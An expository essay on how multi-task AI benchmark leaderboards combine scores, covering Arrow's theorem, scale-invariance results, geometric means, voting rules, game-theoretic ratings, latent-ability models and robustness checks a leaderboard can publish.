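In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem for benchmarks that use only the order of the models on each task. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

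- **Universality:** the rule produces a complete ranking, without cycles, whatever the order of the models on each task.
- **Unanimity:** a model that is better on every task ranks higher.
- **Independence:** the order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, so a third model can't change it.
- **No dictator:** no single task decides the ranking by itself.

An example from Zhang and Hardt shows how the conditions conflict. Three models have the following orders on nine tasks.

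| Number of tasks | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on six of nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so majority comparison is circular and gives no ranking. Mean win rate ties A and B at 10 wins each and puts C last with 7. But adding a slightly worse copy of B breaks the tie, giving B 19 wins and A 16, so the rule fails independence. (Zhang and Hardt count 17 for A, a slip that doesn't change the order.) Ranking by a single task avoids both problems but ignores the other eight tasks.

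According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some critics argue that it is unreasonable to demand all of Arrow's conditions. In practice, leaderboard designers have to choose which one to give up.

### Arbitrary units and zeros

Most tasks produce scores as well as an order. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework so that a rule could use scores, but they help only if they are comparable across tasks. Suppose each task's rating scale has an arbitrary unit and zero, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. A designer might then want the ranking to stay the same when any task's unit and zero change.

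d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, prove that this leads straight back to Arrow's result. Their conditions are that the rule handles every possible table of scores for at least three models, orders two models by those models' scores alone, and ranks a model higher if it is better on every task. If the ranking must also survive separate changes of unit and zero on each task, there is one task on which a higher score always means a higher rank. The other tasks can only break ties.

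Treating the tasks equally makes the problem worse. Suppose model A scores 20 and 40 on two tasks, and model B scores 40 and 20. Equal treatment means that they tie. Now rescale the first task so that 20 becomes 30 and 40 stays at 40, and the second so that 40 becomes 60 and 20 stays at 20. A now has 30 and 60, B still has 40 and 20, and they must still tie because rescaling can't change the ranking. A model with 20 and 40 and a model with 30 and 60 therefore both tie with B, so they must tie with each other, even though the second is better on both tasks. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that under these requirements every model ties with every other.

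The argument assumes that a ranking depends only on the models' lists of scores. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, a note correcting a 1980 paper by Roberts, restates when this holds. The rule must handle every table of scores, order two models by their own scores alone, and rank them equally if they tie on every task.

Min-max scaling sets each task's unit and zero from the best and worst models in the pool, so a change of scale cancels out and every task gets the same treatment. But the results then depend on which models are in the pool, which breaks the condition about other models.

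### True zeros and the geometric mean

A running time of zero means the same in seconds as in minutes. Scores with a true zero like this can be combined with a weighted geometric mean if they are all positive. This mean raises each score to a power that serves as its weight, then multiplies the results.

d'Aspremont and Gevers give the conditions for a rule that ranks lists of positive scores. The rule must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the scores can't overturn a clear preference between two models. It must rank a model higher if it is better on at least one task and no worse on any. And the order must stay the same when each task gets its own new unit. Weighted geometric means with positive weights are the only rules that meet all three. If the rule must also treat the tasks equally, only the ordinary geometric mean remains.

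The proof uses logarithms. Changing a task's unit multiplies all its scores by a constant, which adds a constant to their logarithms. The ranking must therefore stay the same when each task's logarithms shift by a separate constant, and only weighted sums of the logarithms guarantee this. A weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean. This result is broader than Fleming and Wallace's proof for processor benchmarks, which assumed that the rule was a mean with a multiplicative property.

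*Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Tsui and Weymark, 1997) shows that if scores can be zero but not negative, weighted geometric means still qualify, but only under the weaker condition that a model better on every task ranks higher. A single 0 makes the geometric mean 0, so gains on other tasks no longer change it. If scores can also be negative, the only continuous rules left are those that rank models by one task alone.

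*Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof. Suppose an agent scores 1,000 points above random play in one game and 1 point below it in another. Changing each game's units turns these results into 1 above and 1,000 below. So if the agent ranks above random play in the first case, it must also rank above it in the second, and the same holds for any smaller gain or larger loss. Nebel shows, in a few more steps, that one game must then decide every comparison.

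Changing the average can't remove the human reference from Atari scores. The human score sets the unit in each game, and agents sometimes do worse than random play, which gives them negative scores. Any continuous rule that compares two agents without using other agents' scores, and gives the same ranking whichever human is the reference, must either rank agents by a single game or fail to rank some agents above others that they beat in every game.

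Percentages raise a different problem, because they have two natural zeros: no correct answers and no errors.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Geometric mean, % correct | Geometric mean, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 50% | 70.4 | 7.1 |
| B | 90% | 60% | 73.5 | 20.0 |

B ranks first by the geometric mean of correct answers, but A ranks first by the geometric mean of errors. Both calculations use the geometric mean properly, so benchmark designers who apply it to percentages have to justify their choice of whether zero means no correct answers or no errors.

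### Shared units and fixed anchors

D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if all tasks share a unit but each may have its own zero, weighted sums are the only continuous rules that rank a model higher when it is better on every task. If the tasks also share a zero, more rules become possible, including some that give extra weight to each model's worst results.

The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Someone has to defend them, for example by measuring how often users need each task.

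*Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) argues that the usual framework is too strict because it confuses real changes with changes of scale. Suppose all running times fall from 60 to 1. The ranking should stay the same if the unit changed from seconds to minutes, but if the hardware got faster, a rule might sensibly change the ranking, perhaps by ignoring differences too short for anyone to notice. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat both cases alike because the numbers are identical. The paper shows that a rule that also uses the scale has much more freedom.

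A leaderboard can use this freedom by fixing its scales in advance. For tests with right and wrong answers, the simplest anchors are chance and a perfect score:

normalized score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

With four options per question, chance is 25%, so a score of 70% becomes 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. The scale doesn't use a person, program or model as a reference, and new entrants don't change it.

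These anchors still give some tasks more weight than others. One percentage point of accuracy adds 0.0133 to the normalized score on a test with four options and 0.02 on a test with two, which is 1.5 times as much. Tasks where the models' scores vary widely also have more influence on the ranking, as they did in HELM's plain averages. Many tasks also have no perfect score. For GPU kernels, the hardware's physical limit can replace it, but an open-ended video game may have no such limit.

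### Diverse tasks and unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable real benchmarks are. They defined diversity as how much the ranking of models differs between tasks, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for unrelated ones. They defined sensitivity as the most they could shift the overall ranking by making changes they considered irrelevant.

In seven benchmarks that average scores, some of the correct answers were replaced with random ones. If 90% of a task's answers are random, the gaps between models on that task shrink to a tenth of their size, but the expected order stays the same. This affects the average in the same way as cutting the task's weight to a tenth. The main test let the weights of two tasks differ by a factor of at least 100.

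| | Diversity | Share of model pairs reversed | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% of the ranking |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

GLUE and SuperGLUE consist of similar language tasks, while OpenLLM mixes mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs whose order reversed, and 0.77 with the largest change in rank by any one model.

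Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because changing the weights can usually change the order unless all tasks agree on it. It is also debatable whether a hundredfold change in weight is irrelevant when all tasks report percent correct. But OpenLLM was unstable under much milder changes. When every task kept at least half of its correct answers, so that weights differed by at most a factor of two, one of its 100 models could still move about 45 places. Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 of thousands of entries, so many of the scores were probably close.

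For 11 benchmarks that use mean win rate, researchers ranked the top 20% of models and then searched for weaker models whose addition would change that order most. On more than half of these benchmarks, at least one top model could move by half the length of the top-20% list. For the seven benchmarks with only 26 models, that list had about five models, so half its length was two places. On HELM's accuracy leaderboard, with 13 models in the top group, it would be six.

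The correlations were weaker here, at 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt suggest that missing results, which they had to estimate, may be one reason.

### When majority comparison works

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing mean scores with voting rules, and others have followed. The simplest of these rules is majority comparison, which ranks model A above model B if A wins on more tasks. No third model can affect that comparison, but the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

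*Beyond Arrow* asks how often cycles occur in practice. It treats metrics, not tasks, as the voters, so that accuracy, speed and length of output each rank the models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. On formal logic, the result was a cycle:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

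GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. A search found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of orders, but real metrics don't produce every combination. For example, cycles can't occur if the number of metrics is odd and the models fit on a line where each metric has one best model and results get worse with distance from it on either side. Economists call such orders single-peaked. If the metrics are sorted by where their best models fall on the line, the middle metric's best model beats every other model on a majority of metrics. Any model to its left does worse on the middle metric and on all the metrics after it, which together make a majority.

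On questions about human ageing, for instance, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 had the shortest output. The three models can be placed on a line with the second version of GPT-4 in the middle, and that version beat each of the others on two of the three metrics.

Across 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, majority comparison gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random orders. The 93.65% figure is inflated because many of the metric sets contained several nearly identical accuracy measures.

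| Three metrics used | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 100.00% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

Sixty of the 83 sets also had only three to five models, and *Beyond Arrow* finds that the structures that prevent cycles are less common in larger sets. Cycles are therefore likely to be more common on a public leaderboard with dozens of models and many different tasks. Only 40 of 80 machine-learning datasets from the OpenML collection gave a consistent ranking.

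Even then, majority comparison often identified the best models. On another 21 datasets, one model beat every other despite cycles lower down. For the rest, *Beyond Arrow* recommends reporting the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it, which avoids imposing an order that the results don't support. This group was smaller than the full list of models on 18 of those 19 datasets.

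### Borda count and Kemeny's rule

A leaderboard that has to give a full ranking needs a way to break cycles. The Borda count does this by giving a model one point for every model it beats on each task. It ranks models in the same order as mean win rate. *Beyond Arrow* reports that benchmarks are increasingly adopting it, including MTEB, which tests models that turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search.

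Borda prevents a task with huge scores from dominating, but its rankings depend on which models are in the pool as much as those from mean win rate do. In tests on MMLU that used Borda to combine rankings by accuracy, time and length, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects. On world history, the added model was Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 existing models but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Adding it moved Claude from third place to fifth.

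Kemeny's rule instead picks the ranking that conflicts with the fewest head-to-head results. In the nine-task example, the order A, B, C conflicts with 10 of the 27 results: three tasks where B beats A, two where C beats B and five where C beats A. The next best order (B, C, A) conflicts with 12, so Kemeny's rule puts A first. When majority comparison has no cycles or ties, the two methods give the same ranking.

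Kemeny's rule resists some copies but not all. Adding slightly worse copies of B never moves B ahead of A in this example. But if C's developer enters three slightly worse copies of C, B takes first place from A. The order that starts with A then conflicts with 31 results, while the order that puts B first, C and its copies next, and A last conflicts with only 30. Copies of C can change the winner only because the majorities form a cycle. If one model beats each other model on most tasks, Kemeny's rule always puts it first.

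### Ratings that ignore copies

A method from game theory makes copies worthless. In a two-player game, each player picks a model, and the player whose model wins on more tasks receives the difference. In the nine-task example, A beats B by 3 tasks, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1. A player who picks A with probability 5/9, B with probability 1/9 and C with probability 3/9 won't lose on average, whatever the opponent picks. Against this mixture, A gains 3 × 1/9 against B and loses 1 × 3/9 against C, for an average of 0. B and C also average 0.

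A game-theoretic rating is a model's average result against this mixture. A slightly worse copy of B loses to B on all nine tasks, so its rating is −15/9 − 9/9 + 15/9 = −1. No sensible player would choose it, so the mixture and the other ratings stay the same. Under mean win rate, adding the same copy put B ahead of A.

But A, B and C all tie at 0, so the rating doesn't pick a winner from a cycle. When one model beats every other on most tasks, the mixture contains only that model, and each rating becomes a result against the strongest opponent. This is a weakness because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the strongest model was the worst reference for telling the others apart on Arena-Hard. The ratings also depend on the pool, because a genuinely new strong model changes the mixture.

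If a leaderboard lists the same exam twice under different names, an ordinary average counts it twice. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) cites game-theoretic ratings that are robust to duplicated tasks or prompts. One way to achieve this is to have the opponent in the game choose tasks rather than models. A duplicate then gives the opponent no new option. But if one task has lower scores than the others for every model, the opponent will choose only that task, so the scores need a common scale first.

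### Latent-ability models

Most leaderboards assume that every model has taken every test. Latent-ability models drop this assumption by estimating a hidden ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Lin and Lin use the curve

expected score = Φ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates models. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1.

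Suppose an easy benchmark has b = 0, a hard one has b = 2, and a = 1 for both. A model with an ability of 1 should score 84% on the easy benchmark, and a model with an ability of 2 should score 50% on the hard one. If each developer reports only that one result, a plain average ranks the weaker model first, while the latent-ability model ranks them correctly. That works only if other models have scores on both benchmarks, because those scores show how much harder the hard one is.

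The research group Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on a method of this type. According to Lin and Lin, the method estimates capability, difficulty and discrimination from incomplete score tables, which include some scores that other organizations reported.

Lin and Lin tested their own version on 5,371 developer-published scores, which covered about 10% of the possible combinations of 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks. Using all the benchmarks instead of a curated set of ten improved predictions of how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the calculation. In the stricter of two tests, the average rank correlation rose from 0.804 to 0.839.

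To stop repeated benchmarks from gaining influence, Lin and Lin compare the benchmarks' written descriptions and give less weight to those with close matches. Two benchmarks with identical descriptions and no other close matches each get half the weight of a benchmark with none. When Lin and Lin added complete copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weights and 0.63 under the new ones. The new weights made rankings more stable but made almost no difference to the accuracy of predictions. When models reported different benchmarks, the new weights could make rankings less stable than equal weights did, a problem Lin and Lin fixed by calculating separate weights for each model.

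A bigger weakness is that developers choose which results to report. The curves correct for choosing easy benchmarks, but not for choosing benchmarks on which a model does unusually well for its ability, so a developer who publishes only those results will get an inflated estimate of its model's ability. A single ability score also can't show that one model is better at mathematics and another at writing.

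### The rules compared

The table covers the rules from all the cases. "Copies" means slightly worse versions of a model already entered.

| Rule | Depends on reference? | Depends on pool? | Can one task dominate? | Resists copies? | What it rewards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of ratios or human-normalized scores | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Huge gains on a few tasks | Reference needs a justification |
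| Geometric mean of ratios | No, unless clipped | No | Yes, with an extreme ratio | Yes | Equal percentage gains on any task | Needs positive scores |
| Equal-time harmonic mean of speedups | Yes | No | Yes, if very slow | Yes | Fixing the worst slowdowns | One failure can decide the score |
| Weighted sum of raw scores | No | No | Yes, with a large weight or spread | Yes | Gains on heavily weighted tasks | Needs a shared unit and defensible weights |
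| Average from chance to perfect | Only fixed anchors | No | Within limits | Yes | Points wherever they are easiest to gain | Needs a known maximum |
| Median or interquartile mean | Yes | No | No | Yes | Gains on middling tasks | Ignores the best and worst tasks |
| Share of tasks above a threshold | Yes | No | No | Yes | Just reaching the threshold | Ignores the size of gains |
| Min-max scaling over the pool | No | Yes | Within limits | Not always | Gains where the pool's scores are close | Scores change with new entrants |
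| Win rate against one model | Yes | No | No | Yes | Narrow wins over that model | Reference grows old |
| Mean win rate or Borda count | No | Yes | No | No | Narrow wins over many models | Ignores margins |
| Bradley-Terry on all pairs | No | Yes | No | Not always | Wins by any margin | Many comparisons |
| Kemeny's rule | No | Only with cycles | No | Not always | Narrow wins on most tasks | Slow to compute for large pools |
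| Game-theoretic rating over models | No | Yes | No | Yes | Good results against the strongest models | May leave the top models tied |
| Latent-ability model | No | Yes | Within limits | Not always | Strong results on the benchmarks reported | Assumes a single ability |

A ranking by geometric mean is independent of the reference only if all models have results on the same tasks, which was not the case when KernelBench-Verified left out failed kernels. A win rate against a fixed outside model resists manipulation by copied models only because the reference stays the same. If the leaderboard always uses its current leader as the reference, a new entrant that takes the lead can change every score.

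### Checks that any leaderboard can publish

A leaderboard that has stored its results for each task can test its own ranking with a spreadsheet, without running any model again.

**A leaderboard can report how much weight each task carries.** For an average, a task's weight is how much the overall score rises when a model goes from the worst to the best result on that task. By this measure, one question-answering task on HELM Long Context would have counted about five times as much as summarizing novels. For a harmonic mean, the weight is the task's share of the sum of reciprocals, which would have shown how few tasks determine SWE-fficiency's scores.

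A leaderboard can recalculate its ranking with several references, as the OpenMHC team did. Similar references give similar weights, so the check is more demanding if at least one reference is nearly perfect on some task and poor on others. The leaderboard should also report changes in rank below the top three, where most developers compete.

Leaderboard maintainers can test a ranking by removing each model in turn and recalculating the order, which takes 40 recalculations for 40 models. If removing one model changes the order of two others, they can mark those two as unresolved. This test misses changes that appear only when several models are removed together. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package based on Zhang and Hardt's work, measures a benchmark's diversity and its sensitivity to changes such as adding weak models.

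*Beyond Arrow* resampled MMLU's questions at random and recalculated the rankings for accuracy, time and length. Where majority comparison had given a consistent ranking on the original questions, the winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the new samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%. Resampling shows how much a ranking depends on the chance selection of questions, which changing the reference or the pool doesn't reveal.

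A leaderboard could combine these results and show them as a range next to each rank, as Arena already does for uncertainty in its votes. Publishing the raw results for each task is more useful, because outsiders can then try rules that the organizers didn't consider. Chen and colleagues were able to rescore GSO and SWE-fficiency only because results for each task were public.

### What no rule prevents

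An aggregation rule uses only scores, so it can't distinguish a model that learned to solve a task from one that trained on the answers. The choice of rule affects only how much cheating can improve a model's rank. Suppose a rival beats a developer's model on 12 of 20 tasks and leads by 1 point on average, or 20 points in total. If the developer raises one score from 60 to 90 by training on the test, its model takes the lead under a plain average. Under majority comparison, the developer would have to turn three losses into wins, though each could take only a fraction of a point if the scores are close.

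Aggregation rules can't reliably correct false measurements. AlpacaEval's judge gave high marks to a useless constant answer, and some CUDA-L1 kernels had false running times. A median or a cap could have limited the effect of a few such results, but not of a fault that affects most tasks. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport a probability, but a forecaster can still submit the market price as their own forecast.

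An aggregation rule also can't correct for results that nobody submits. If a developer tests many variants privately and publishes only the best one, the leaderboard receives a single, genuine score. Protection has to come instead from tests that developers haven't seen, checks that the work was done, and a public record of every attempt.
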